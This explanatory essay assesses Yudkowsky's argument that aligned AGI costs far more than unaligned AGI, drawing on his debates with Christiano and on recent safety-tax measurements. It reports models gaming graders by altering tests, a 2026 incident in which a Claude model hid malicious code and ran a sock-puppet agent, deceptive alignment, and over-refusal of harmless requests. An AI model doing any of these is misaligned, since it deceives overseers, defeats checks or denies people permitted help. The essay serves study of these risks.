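# Why Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI expect aligned AGI to cost much more than unaligned AGI

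## How much longer an aligned AGI would take: the 2017 claim

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded it in 2000 and has shaped its outlook since. MIRI focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence, an AI well beyond the best humans in every important field. According to *The Problem*, MIRI's research scientists now believe that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, it will cause an unprecedented catastrophe.

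Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what its builders intend, including in situations they could not test. The alignment tax is the extra time and computing power an aligned system needs, and the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one. The larger the tax, the bigger the head start a careful company needs to build AGI before careless ones do.

People use the phrase for different things, and some of the disagreement comes from mixing them up. Building time is the extra months or years a project spends on safety before its system is ready. Running performance is what the finished system loses when safety measures make it get questions wrong, refuse harmless requests, or need computing power for monitoring. Discovery time is how long it takes to find an alignment method that works at all, which may be thirty years even if the method takes only an afternoon to apply.

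### Fifty percent or two years

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) estimated how much longer an aligned AGI would take to build. He published the article that February on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, for people who accepted the basic case for worrying about AI but doubted that making it safe would take much longer.

It compares two projects with the same ideas about how to make AI capable and similar computing power. One is responsible: it hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner. In the ordinary case, Yudkowsky claims, the responsible project needs at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. (Serial time is time on the calendar, the kind that extra staff working in parallel cannot compress.)

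If the corner-cutting project takes T years, the careful one takes at least T + min(T/2, 2) years. One year becomes at least one and a half, three become four and a half, and six become eight. Above four years, the minimum added time stays at two years, so it shrinks as a share of the project's length. A ten-year project would take at least twelve years, an increase of 20%.

The bar for a careful project is lower than it sounds, since a project with a 26% chance of success meets it. The two projects also produce different systems: the careless one ends with an "unlimited superintelligence", while the careful one ends with an aligned "advanced AI", by which Yudkowsky mostly has in mind a "Task AGI" built to carry out limited jobs. So the careful team takes longer and may produce a weaker system. That makes the claim bolder but also harder to check, since nobody could compare the completion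 dates of two equally capable systems.

The article is also inconsistent about what the two projects share. In the formal statement, they share discoveries about AI capabilities. Near the end, they share a stock of ideas and methods, not limited to capabilities. Under the first wording, the careful team's delay includes any time it spends inventing alignment methods. Under the second, both teams already have those methods, so only the work of applying them counts. The 50% reads most naturally as the time for that work (code, tests and approvals), and any time spent on discovery would be added to it.

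Nine months later, Yudkowsky used the same rule in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a MIRI dialogue about secure software. Coral, a security expert, tells an investor to expect an extra two years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and calls this "a very, very optimistic lower bound".

### Good goals do not come with intelligence

The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An AI could be intelligent enough to cure a disease without caring whether anyone gets well. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) makes the related point that artificial agents would not share humanity's evolutionary history, so we have no reason to expect them to have human motives, although more resources would help them achieve nearly any goal they had.

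In Yudkowsky's view, a project has to schedule separate work to make an AI care about what its builders want. He allows that a general enough AI might develop computer vision without separate work, but it would not come to care about its builders' wishes that way.

That much seems right, but it only shows that alignment takes some extra work. The orthogonality thesis is as consistent with an afternoon of extra work as with a decade. Yudkowsky more or less concedes this by asking readers to grant a second premise, that alignment is "not completely trivial". He then says he is puzzled that anyone who grants both could still resist the 50% figure, but the amount of extra work needs a separate argument.

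### Rockets and operating systems

The claim comes mainly from engineering. Yudkowsky lists six demands a builder might make of a system: safety of any kind, robust behaviour in new situations that can't be tested in advance, robustness under strong forces, reliable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure, resilience against strong optimisation, and conformity to a user's complicated wishes. He says that any one of these normally adds at least 50% to development time, and that an aligned AGI needs all six. He does not multiply the increases together (six of 50% each would make development take more than eleven times as long), but he says it would be unusually lucky for a system that needs even two of them to take less than 50% longer.

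One example is a space probe that nobody can correct after launch, which needs extraordinary checking beforehand. NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, keep it smaller than the big Linux systems and are slow to approve each piece of code. Surgery on a person takes longer than surgery on a large plant would if it were acceptable for a tenth of the plants to die.

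Resilience against optimisation needs the most explanation, and MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) explains it best. Ordinary software gets into strange states rarely and by accident. If something is searching for those states, their rarity is no protection, because the search can find behaviour the designers never imagined. The searcher is an attacker in computer security and, in Yudkowsky's picture of AGI, the system itself as it pursues its goals.

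Not all of these comparisons measure time, though. NASA's hundredfold figure is a monetary cost, which need not mean a hundredfold delay, because money can pay for reviewers who work in parallel. Part of what OpenBSD gave up was scope. In the dialogue, Coral remarks that it cannot do a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular Linux system, does. That loss of performance becomes a delay only if a team insists on having everything.

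A bigger difficulty is that a careless builder would also have to pay for much of the work that makes a product safe. Yudkowsky writes that most of the cost of a rocket is having the rocket not explode, but a careless company pays most of that cost too, because it can't sell rockets that explode. The careful company is therefore at little disadvantage. The same applies to AI wherever ignoring instructions makes for a worse product. A coding assistant that deletes its customers' files will lose those customers, so even a company with no interest in safety would pay to fix it.

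Alignment work has already made AI more capable once, on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers worried about alignment did much of the early work on it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* points out that the method made leading models both less toxic and better at their tasks, and that the big laboratories adopted it to stay competitive. The essay quotes Anthropic's 2022 paper on the method, which reported that alignment training had improved its models' capabilities. OpenAI did see small losses on standard benchmarks when it trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, but a project that cut corners in 2022 by skipping human feedback would still have fallen behind.

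Coral has an argument that appears to rule this out. Given equal tools and people, any unusually fast way of doing something carefully can become an even faster, careless way if the checks are left out. This is a strong argument that the careful way takes longer, but it has no bearing on whether the difference is 50% or 2%. It also assumes that the careful steps can be removed without making the product worse, whereas removing human feedback from a 2022 chatbot results in a worse chatbot.

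Yudkowsky has a better reply elsewhere in the dialogue. He argues that ordinary teams fix the bugs that crash their systems in ordinary testing and then ship, leaving in the flaws that appear only under adverse pressure. On this view, the market will pay only for obedience that customers can see, not for anything deeper. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes a similar point from a quite different perspective, complaining that current alignment work mostly solves the old problem of building a product people will pay for.

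So the analogies apply more narrowly. The careful project's extra work is the alignment work that companies don't already fund because customers notice the results. The rocket analogy doesn't show how much work that is.

### Building what nobody fully understands

Yudkowsky next argues that a team that cannot tell which part will fail has to strengthen every part. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, far longer than anyone can have required, because their builders did not know how little stone would do. Good engineering lets a builder stop at the minimum, but a project in a hurry to build AGI will not have engineering that good. Yudkowsky's example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986 when a rubber O-ring seal on one of its boosters failed. The example is imperfect, since some of the boosters' engineers had warned about those seals beforehand, but the principle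 does not depend on it.

What would that involve? The article offers a list of likely delays:

- The AI may redesign only small parts of itself, so programmers must build by hand abilities that the careless project gets from self-improvement.
- The team builds monitoring tools, including a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first.
- Major events go through a human, whose speed then limits the whole system.
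- Before the AI acts, the team talks through what it expects to happen, while other programmers slow it down and examine its internal workings.
- The team cannot rent Amazon's servers, because it does not trust Amazon with the code.
- When something surprising happens, everyone stops to find out why, where the careless team would try patches until the thing ran again.

Several of these are good candidates for serial time, because human approval and the investigation of surprises are hard to speed up by hiring. Others slow the finished system more than they slow its construction, so the list mixes construction time with running performance. Overbuilding also does not always take longer. The Romans used extra stone, and an AI company can often use extra computing power, by running a second model alongside the first.

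The list is also dated. In 2017 Yudkowsky pictured an AGI assembled from many designed components, with rules about where "an enormous deepnet" could not go because nobody would be able to see inside it. Today's leading systems are almost entirely enormous deepnets. A company could not follow that rule without abandoning the technology, which would add far more than 50% to its development time. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that caution requires this and that no company is being cautious.

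Yudkowsky's last premise is that people underestimate how long projects take, especially AI projects. Researchers once gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer job. In one experiment, students gave the same estimates for an average case as for a best case, and the actual outcome was slightly worse than their worst-case estimates. On this argument, anyone who expects alignment to add only a little time should raise that estimate.

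One example comes from alignment research itself. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on human feedback at OpenAI, recalls aiming to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more ambitious scheme by the end of that year. Both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

But the careless project will be late as well. If it is planned to take 3 years and the aligned project 4.5, and both take 2.5 times as long as planned, they will take 7.5 and 11.25 years, and the aligned project will still take 1.5 times as long. The ratio rises only if alignment work overruns by more than the rest of the work. That is plausible, since alignment work is newer and less familiar, but it needs a separate argument, which general advice about optimism does not provide.

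### What safety costs current models

None of this evidence comes from AI systems, because little such evidence existed in 2017. Researchers have since measured the drawbacks of safety training and safeguards in real models.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained in step-by-step reasoning. They trained it for safety with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers, using two versions of the data. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short stock thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain includes a long chain of reasoning before the answer. The researchers then tested the model on three sets of mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen.

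| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on flat refusals left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. Each kind of safety training took between ten and fifteen minutes on eight processors, so it severely reduced performance but added almost no development time.

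Yudkowsky could take comfort from the first two rows. Making the model better at reasoning made it far readier to help with harm, which is roughly what someone who believes in orthogonality would expect. The ten minutes are less comfortable. In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that recognising value-laden concepts does not come free with learning about the world. A thousand examples are surely too few to teach a model what harm is. It had most likely picked that up from ordinary text, and the safety training attached a refusal to it. (Knowing what people value is a different thing from caring about it, of course, and the thesis was always about the caring.)

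Later work has greatly reduced the loss of performance. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces much of the loss to training examples that come from other models or people and don't match how the target model reasons. Compared with ordinary training, rewriting the examples to fit the target model raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on DirectRefusal and 21.2% on another dataset.

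In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the training step itself. At each step they computed the adjustment *s* that would most improve safety and the adjustment *r* that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflicted (*s·r* was negative), they replaced *s* with *s* − (*s·r*/|*r*|²)*r*, which removes the part of *s* that opposes *r*. To a first approximation, the safety training then cannot harm reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93, while average performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. On a 14-billion-parameter model, performance rose by half a point.

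The safety training barely reduced reasoning, but it made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse many more harmless requests. On harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the original model refused about 5% of the time, and the safety-trained model refused 48%. Extra training on harmless examples lowered this to 22% but made the model slightly less safe. The near-zero loss in reasoning seems to have been measured on the version that refused 48%, since the safety scores match.

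Safeguards outside the main model add the least overhead. Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement that flags 0.05% of traffic. It first runs a check that needs very little computing, using numbers the main model has already computed, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding check. By the paper's figures, the replacement needs less than 4% of the computing the first system did, which would put the overhead at around 1% of the model's own computing. People spent over 1,700 hours attacking it as a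 test, which is about one person's working year and little for a company of Anthropic's size.

MIRI would say that all of these researchers are estimating the cost of the wrong thing. They measure whether a model refuses users' bad requests, which anyone can test and correct. The 2017 claim is about an AI that has to behave well the first time it runs in conditions nobody could test. Good test scores cannot show what else training has put into the model, a gap Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem. On this view, no amount of today's methods can substitute for the missing one. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the central claim of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" will kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky says he does not think the task is impossible in principle.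 The difficulty, in his view, is that nobody yet has methods that would work.

The first part of this reply is sound. None of these experiments compares how long a careful project and a careless one take, and how a model treats its users is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. But the appeal to missing methods weakens Yudkowsky's 2017 argument. He asked what experienced software manager would believe that a safe AGI takes only 1.5 times as long, and the question had force because managers know how much time a demanding standard adds. They know this from applying methods that already exist, as NASA did when it paid for code review, and have no comparable experience of waiting for a method that does not exist.

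## Why safety is harder to train for than capability

Paul Christiano had a candidate for the missing method. He explained the reasoning behind it in a November 2016 blog post, which Morgan S (2026) revisits in *Prosaic AI alignment*. He argued there that people might build AGI with roughly the techniques they already had, without learning anything fundamental about intelligence. He thought nobody would know how to align such an AGI, and he wanted a method that would work with ordinary machine learning.

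His proposal, capability amplification, makes a strong AI out of a weak one that people already trust:

1. Start with a person and a simple AI, weak enough to be safe.
2. Give the person many copies of that AI as assistants. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, hands these to the copies and combines their answers, so the team can do more than any of its members.
3. Train a new AI to give the answers the team would give, only faster.
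4. Give the person many copies of the new AI, and repeat.

Christiano's model for this was AlphaGo, the Go program. Its neural network proposes good moves, and a search that looks ahead from them finds better ones. Training then adjusts the network to propose the moves the search would have found, which makes the next search stronger. If the same method worked for general reasoning, the alignment tax could be small, because a careful company would use the same kind of networks as everyone else.

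*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) explains why Yudkowsky did not expect the proposal to work, and includes Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the plan, but he thought its difficulties were severe and could not see any single version that avoided all of them.

### A program that solves the cube and does something else

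Suppose a company wants an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It can run whatever program the AI writes, check whether the cube is solved, count the moves and train the AI on the score. If the program also manipulates the computer's memory so that it gives off mobile-phone signals, the score stays the same. This is an example of the X-and-only-X problem, in which it is easy to test whether a program does X but hard to test whether it does only X, because nobody can list in advance everything else it might do.

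This gives Yudkowsky a better argument than the rocket comparison did for why aligned AGI takes more work, because it identifies work that the careless team can skip. That team plugs in its test for X and lets the training run, while the careful team "has to solve new basic problems" before it can trust the result. Yudkowsky counts this among the difficulties that together "extremely plausibly" add two years. He gave the same figure in 2017, and he doesn't derive it here either.

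Christiano's answer had two parts. The first is informed oversight, in which a smarter AI checks the actions of the AI in training for side effects a person would miss. The overseer would also see some of the other AI's internal workings, perhaps because the two share part of a network. The second part deals with rare failures that ordinary tests would not catch. Researchers would look for the situations in which the AI was likely to behave worst, try to prove that it would not misbehave, or learn enough about its internals to see why it wouldn't. Christiano called both parts hard but saw no reason yet for great pessimism. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

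Christiano accepts that the careful team has extra problems to solve. On his plan, most of the extra effort goes into finding the solutions. Once somebody knows how to make informed oversight work, applying it might take little more than the computing power for a second AI.

Training on cube scores could produce phone signals because, as Christiano wrote, training optimises the AI only for X but may produce an AI that is itself optimising for Y. Yudkowsky's usual example is human evolution, which a commenter on the post quoted from his interview with Sam Harris. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced humans, who have hundreds of goals, none of which is spreading genes. An AI with goals of its own could likewise score well on X and use its position to pursue Y.

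In the discussion under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano gave three reasons for doubting that evolution is much evidence of how hard the problem is. Evolution did nothing to prevent the mismatch, whereas engineers would at least train the AI in situations where X and its likely substitutes lead to different behavior, or where nobody seems to be watching. Engineers could also supervise each AI with another that is nearly as smart. Finally, they need only something like docility, which he thought much easier to breed for than devotion to one precise goal.

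The first reason is a sound point about the analogy. The third is a guess, since nobody has bred a docile animal smarter than its breeder. Another commenter replied that everyone doing safety work at MIRI and OpenAI agreed that some engineering of a kind evolution didn't do would produce a safe and useful AGI. They disagreed about "the kind and amount of work" required, which determines how much harder an aligned AGI would be to build than an unaligned one.

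### Copying a person

Yudkowsky saw one real idea in Christiano's plan. If an AI copied a decent person exactly, its outputs would have only the properties that the person's would have had, with no hidden Y. But exact copying is hard. Building a program that beats Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, is easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from Shusaku's. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky argued that, similarly, an AI that copied a human being perfectly would probably have to be smarter than any human being. The company would then need a dangerous, unaligned superintelligence before it could take the first step towards an aligned one. Somebody could also build a dangerous AGI before a careful project could build its imitators, which would give a careless project time to finish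 first.

Whether the company could settle for a rougher copy depends on what "rough" means. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with an AI that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, if everyone knew this was the only difference. But an AI that merely passed for human in conversation would offer no protection against any Y that a human can't detect.

Christiano agreed with nearly all of this. He did not think perfect imitation was plausible and had not been relying on it. His imitators could make many mistakes, as long as informed oversight kept them from working towards anything harmful. Yudkowsky's dilemma therefore does not refute the plan, but it leaves the plan almost entirely dependent on informed oversight, which nobody knew how to do.

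Language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and they could hold a convincing conversation years before they could do most skilled work. Rough imitation of people has therefore proved much easier than Yudkowsky's argument suggested. He was right, though, that it doesn't guarantee safety. Even if a model can write like a considerate person, its makers still know rather little about what it will do when given a computer and a difficult assignment.

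### Good people running a machine they don't understand

A team of trustworthy copies might not be trustworthy as a whole. Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who knows no Chinese but produces sensible answers in Chinese by following written rules for shuffling symbols. The man can't make the answers reflect his own taste in restaurants. Similarly, thousands of kind people could each carry out one small step of a computation without any of them knowing that it was being used to design a weapon.

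Christiano had described people who each work for a single day and pass messages along, without any of them seeing the whole task. (The limit is a day because a real person has to do the work for every training example, which makes the data expensive.) Yudkowsky was not sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel. He asked how workers who can barely learn algebra in a day could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no everyday metaphor. He could imagine them doing it only by operating, step by step, a machine that understood what they did not, and then their good intentions would have no influence on what the machine did.

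Christiano replied that his argument was based on misalignment having causes, not on a claim that a system of aligned parts is aligned. If the first agents aren't optimising for anything harmful, he argued, and the way of combining them adds no harmful optimisation, the combination should be safe too. One commenter found this incredible, given how often human employees work against their employers. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove such pressures and didn't claim to have done so. He listed several that worried him, including ideas that spread through the team because they are good at spreading.

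Christiano noted in both of his replies on the point that people can test whether hard thinking can be broken into small pieces. A reader in the discussion found it plausible that large teams of scientists thinking for one week each could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress, because a week is long enough to absorb what others have learned and add to it. But the reader thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors". Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in an alignment newsletter, was most worried about the objection that hard thinking may not break into small pieces and the one about imitation. He hoped that experiments would settle the first.

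The objection is a weaker argument about the alignment tax in general than X-and-only-X because it applies to only one design. A company that gave each copy a month would avoid much of the problem, but its training data would be more expensive.

### A million predictors and 14 million days

The exchange also includes a numerical example, based on a method Christiano had once described to Yudkowsky for getting faithful imitation out of AIs that nobody trusts. The company trains a million predictors, varied enough that at least one will be honest. Where their predictions disagree, it checks what a real person does and throws out the predictors that were wrong. Running a million predictors instead of one costs a million times as much.

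The checking is expensive as well. Yudkowsky imagined a team exchanging a quadrillion messages (10¹⁵), of which an attacker needs to corrupt only a billion (10⁹), or one in a million. A dishonest predictor has to reserve about a millionth of its probability for the corrupted messages, so it gives slightly too little to what people really write. If the honest predictor gives a person's real output probability *p*, the dishonest one gives it *p*(1 − 10⁻⁶). After *n* checks, the odds on the dishonest predictor, relative to the honest one, have shrunk by a factor of

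(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

A million checks therefore give odds of only about 2.7 to 1 against it. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 million checks. Predictors can also gamble on unpredictable details, as people bet on coin flips, and among a million predictors, about a thousand will gain a 1,000-to-1 advantage by luck. Cancelling that advantage requires another 6.9 million checks, for a total of roughly 14 million.

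Each check takes one person a day of thought, so 14 million checks would take about 56,000 people a year. A government could just about arrange that. But Yudkowsky suspected that the company would need 14 million checks for each bad predictor. With close to a million bad predictors, the work would take the whole population of the world more than four years.

Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough, given some plausible assumptions and tricky mathematics. He had also largely given up on the million predictors by then, in favour of verification and looking inside networks, so neither figure estimates the overhead of the plan he held in 2018. Yudkowsky said in a note added to the post that he too might see a way to use fewer samples.

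Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to agreement on how much slowdown would be too much. Yudkowsky said he could start to take an interest in a scheme with around a 20-fold slowdown, if it met his other conditions, but that a millionfold slowdown was hopeless because no project would ever be that far ahead of its rivals. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was hopeless and called even a tenfold one "almost totally doomed".

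If a project's computing power doubled every year, it would need about 3.3 years to make up a tenfold slowdown, 4.3 years for a twentyfold one and 20 years for a millionfold one. The optimist was therefore asking for a smaller slowdown than the pessimist. Both thought that an aligned system had to be competitive, but they disagreed about whether anyone could build a competitive one.

### Models that game their graders

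AI companies have since done much of what Yudkowsky described the careless team doing. They train models on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, and the models have become extremely good at them. The models have also learned reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the work. For instance, a model might alter the tests instead of fixing the faulty code.

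Reward hacking differs from the X-and-only-X problem in a way that matters for cost, though people sometimes treat it as proof of that problem. A model that alters the tests hasn't achieved X, and a better grader would catch it. In Yudkowsky's example, the grader is perfect and the cube really is solved, yet the phone signals still go out. Customers would push even a careless company to fix a bad grader, so the repair adds little to the alignment tax.

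An incident from 2026 comes closer to Yudkowsky's worry. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave one of Anthropic's Claude models a challenge in a safety evaluation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the model posted malicious code to a real software project. When the human maintainer got in the way, the model hid what it had done and set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. A score for completing the challenge would have missed the deception. But one incident can't establish how often models behave like this or how much work it would take to stop them.

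People who work on these systems interpret such evidence differently. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. Christiano has become much more alarmed. In November 2026, two months after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning that AI systems could well take over within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field summarises his and Hinton's diagnosis in terms close to those of 2018: training rewards a model for a high score, which is not the same as teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading.

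Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view in *Paul Christiano*, an interview from that month. Christiano expects that repairing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He puts the risk of a takeover within a year at around 10%, and wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

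Much of Christiano's alarm is about speed, so it doesn't clearly vindicate Yudkowsky. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a problem that would be manageable in ten years can be deadly in one. His odds are also about whether the current approaches will work, not how long it would take to find or apply one that does. The passage of time is better evidence for Yudkowsky. In 2018 he estimated that the whole class of difficulties would add about two years to a project building AGI, and eight years later Christiano still can't point to a method he would expect to succeed. Those weren't eight years of a leading laboratory's full effort, so they don't refute the estimate, but if it includes the time needed to discover a method, two years now looks low.

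## Why a careful project cannot simply finish later

A careful project that needs two extra years is in trouble only if something terrible happens during those years. Yudkowsky explained why he expects that to happen in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a June 2022 post that he described as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". About a quarter of its 43 numbered items explain how a delay would lead to catastrophe.

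At some point somebody will run an AI that is able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try, because if it goes wrong, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. The leading project can't put it off for long, since he expects five other actors to be able to build such an AI within two years of the leader. Building only a weak, harmless AI wouldn't help, because it couldn't stop the other five. The leader therefore has to use its AI for a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents everyone else from building a catastrophic AGI. An AI capable of that is dangerous, but its builders can only have trained it at a level where they could survive its mistakes, so its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions it has never met.

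Yudkowsky's standard for success is very low. He would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. He doesn't require proofs, or an AI that shares human values exactly. He also thinks that a project able to get the risk below near-certainty could probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort. If so, a company has to do nearly all the extra work that alignment requires before it gets any benefit.

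### The textbook from the future

Yudkowsky imagines that we get a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He writes that people with that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

His example of a simple idea that took decades to arrive comes from neural networks. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and applies a function to the total, *x*. Most early networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number to between 0 and 1. Training sends corrections backwards through the network and multiplies them at each layer by the slope of that function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so over ten layers this factor alone shrinks a correction by at least 4¹⁰, or about a million times, and the early layers hardly learn. The replacement, called ReLU, is just max(*x*, 0), and switching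 to it takes about one line of code. Its slope is 1 for every positive *x*, so it doesn't shrink the corrections there.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers are still at the sigmoid stage, so in his 2022 account nearly all the extra time goes into discovering careful methods, and applying them takes some part of six months. The 50% extra time in the 2017 estimate, by contrast, was mainly for applying such methods. He doesn't estimate how long discovering them would take, though he suggests that people could do it in a hundred years with unlimited retries.

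The six months aren't an estimate of the alignment tax, because they cover the whole project and not only the extra time that alignment adds. A careless team with the same book might finish in three months.

A head start can give a project time for extra testing, but it helps much less if the project needs a discovery that may take decades. A careful project doesn't have to make that discovery itself, though. Anyone can work on it years ahead of time, and once somebody publishes a method that works, every project can use it. The size of the lead would then matter again, because applying the method still takes time. In an online discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky said that alignment was waiting on a miracle, and that even after a miracle, a project would still have work to do before anyone else caught up.

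### How far behind the others are

In that discussion, he repeatedly estimated that another project would build its own AGI three months to two years after the first. He expected DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to build AGI first and another developer to follow about a year later. He thought that after two years the technology would start to reach careless companies, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that had stolen the code.

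A two-year lead would just about cover the minimum delay that Yudkowsky gave in 2017 for a careful project. A three-month lead would cover it only if the project was very short.

Measured leads are closer to the short end. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. A few months earlier, it had estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best closed ones. The top American laboratories also tend to overtake one another within months. If safety adds 50% to development time, a seven-month lead makes up for the delay only if the project would otherwise take 14 months or less, and a three-month lead only if it would take six months or less.

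The true lead could be longer than these estimates, because they compare published models and miss whatever the leading companies keep private. They also measure how quickly others catch up on tests, and catching up on AGI may take more computing power than the followers have. But theft could make the lead much shorter, and a lead doesn't help if the company that holds it doesn't want to use the time for safety.

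Yudkowsky's time limit has therefore proved about right, though the real limit may be shorter than his two years. He added that if the biggest actors all held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both chips and algorithms stopped everywhere. MIRI now demands something close to that worldwide stop.

### Stopping everyone else

The usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI. Yudkowsky uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop the other projects, not as a plan he recommends.

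He claims that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. If people could stop their rivals on their own, they could do it now. They can't, because the rivals are about as strong as they are and don't want to be stopped. The AI would have to work out a plan that its builders couldn't, so they wouldn't be able to check it properly.

This argument doesn't show that only a dangerous AI could do what people can't do now. A company with a million copies of a merely competent AI could guard its own models, search for signs of secret training runs and test other companies' systems far more thoroughly than its staff could. None of that requires a plan beyond human understanding, though it might not be enough to stop a determined rival.

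Christiano made a similar objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to the list. He thought the search for one pivotal act led to unrealistic stories. He argued that aligned AIs could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and taking opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow. He also pointed out that a laboratory powerful enough to burn the world's GPUs could dictate terms to every government, and that governments would correctly treat it as a threat.

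Another researcher proposed deploying AI gradually, with slightly higher stakes each time. Yudkowsky asked what the project would actually do with these deployments before a careless rival destroyed the world six months later. The researcher suggested alignment research, regulatory bodies and monitoring systems. These are reasonable suggestions, but few regulatory bodies have been set up within six months.

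Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about the speed of progress. If one project suddenly jumps far ahead, it could carry out a pivotal act and may need to. If all projects advance together, none has the necessary advantage, and safety depends on the careful projects staying slightly ahead and catching others' failures early. The short leads of recent years look more like the second case. That counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a lone leader, but it also leaves the leader even less time to be careful.

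### Learning from failures people survive

The danger of the first critical try depends on how much developers can learn before it. They cannot train an AI on actions that kill the people who score those actions, so the training has to happen at safe levels of capability.

Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only at higher levels of ability, such as an AI behaving well in order to fool its makers. If this deception appears about as early as the average problem, around half of all the problems will first appear after it, when developers can no longer trust their tests. If abilities increase suddenly, many of these problems could arrive together. He cites human evolution as evidence. People spread their genes fairly well until a late and very rapid rise in intelligence let them invent contraception.

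In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the comparison between evolution and AI training. They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that evolution can change only the genome, which contains very little of what ends up in a brain, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel. If everyone around a child condemns lending money at interest, the child will almost certainly grow up to condemn it too.

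Developers have far more influence over a model than evolution had over us. A common reply is that precise control doesn't help when the training examples fit many different sets of values equally well. That also seems right, since developers can't train the model in situations that are too dangerous to create.

Christiano agreed that the first critical try has to succeed. But he objected that Yudkowsky often went further and claimed that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from them. He thought the real trouble was that nothing would force a company to solve the problem before pressing on, which adds much more difficulty for institutions than for scientists.

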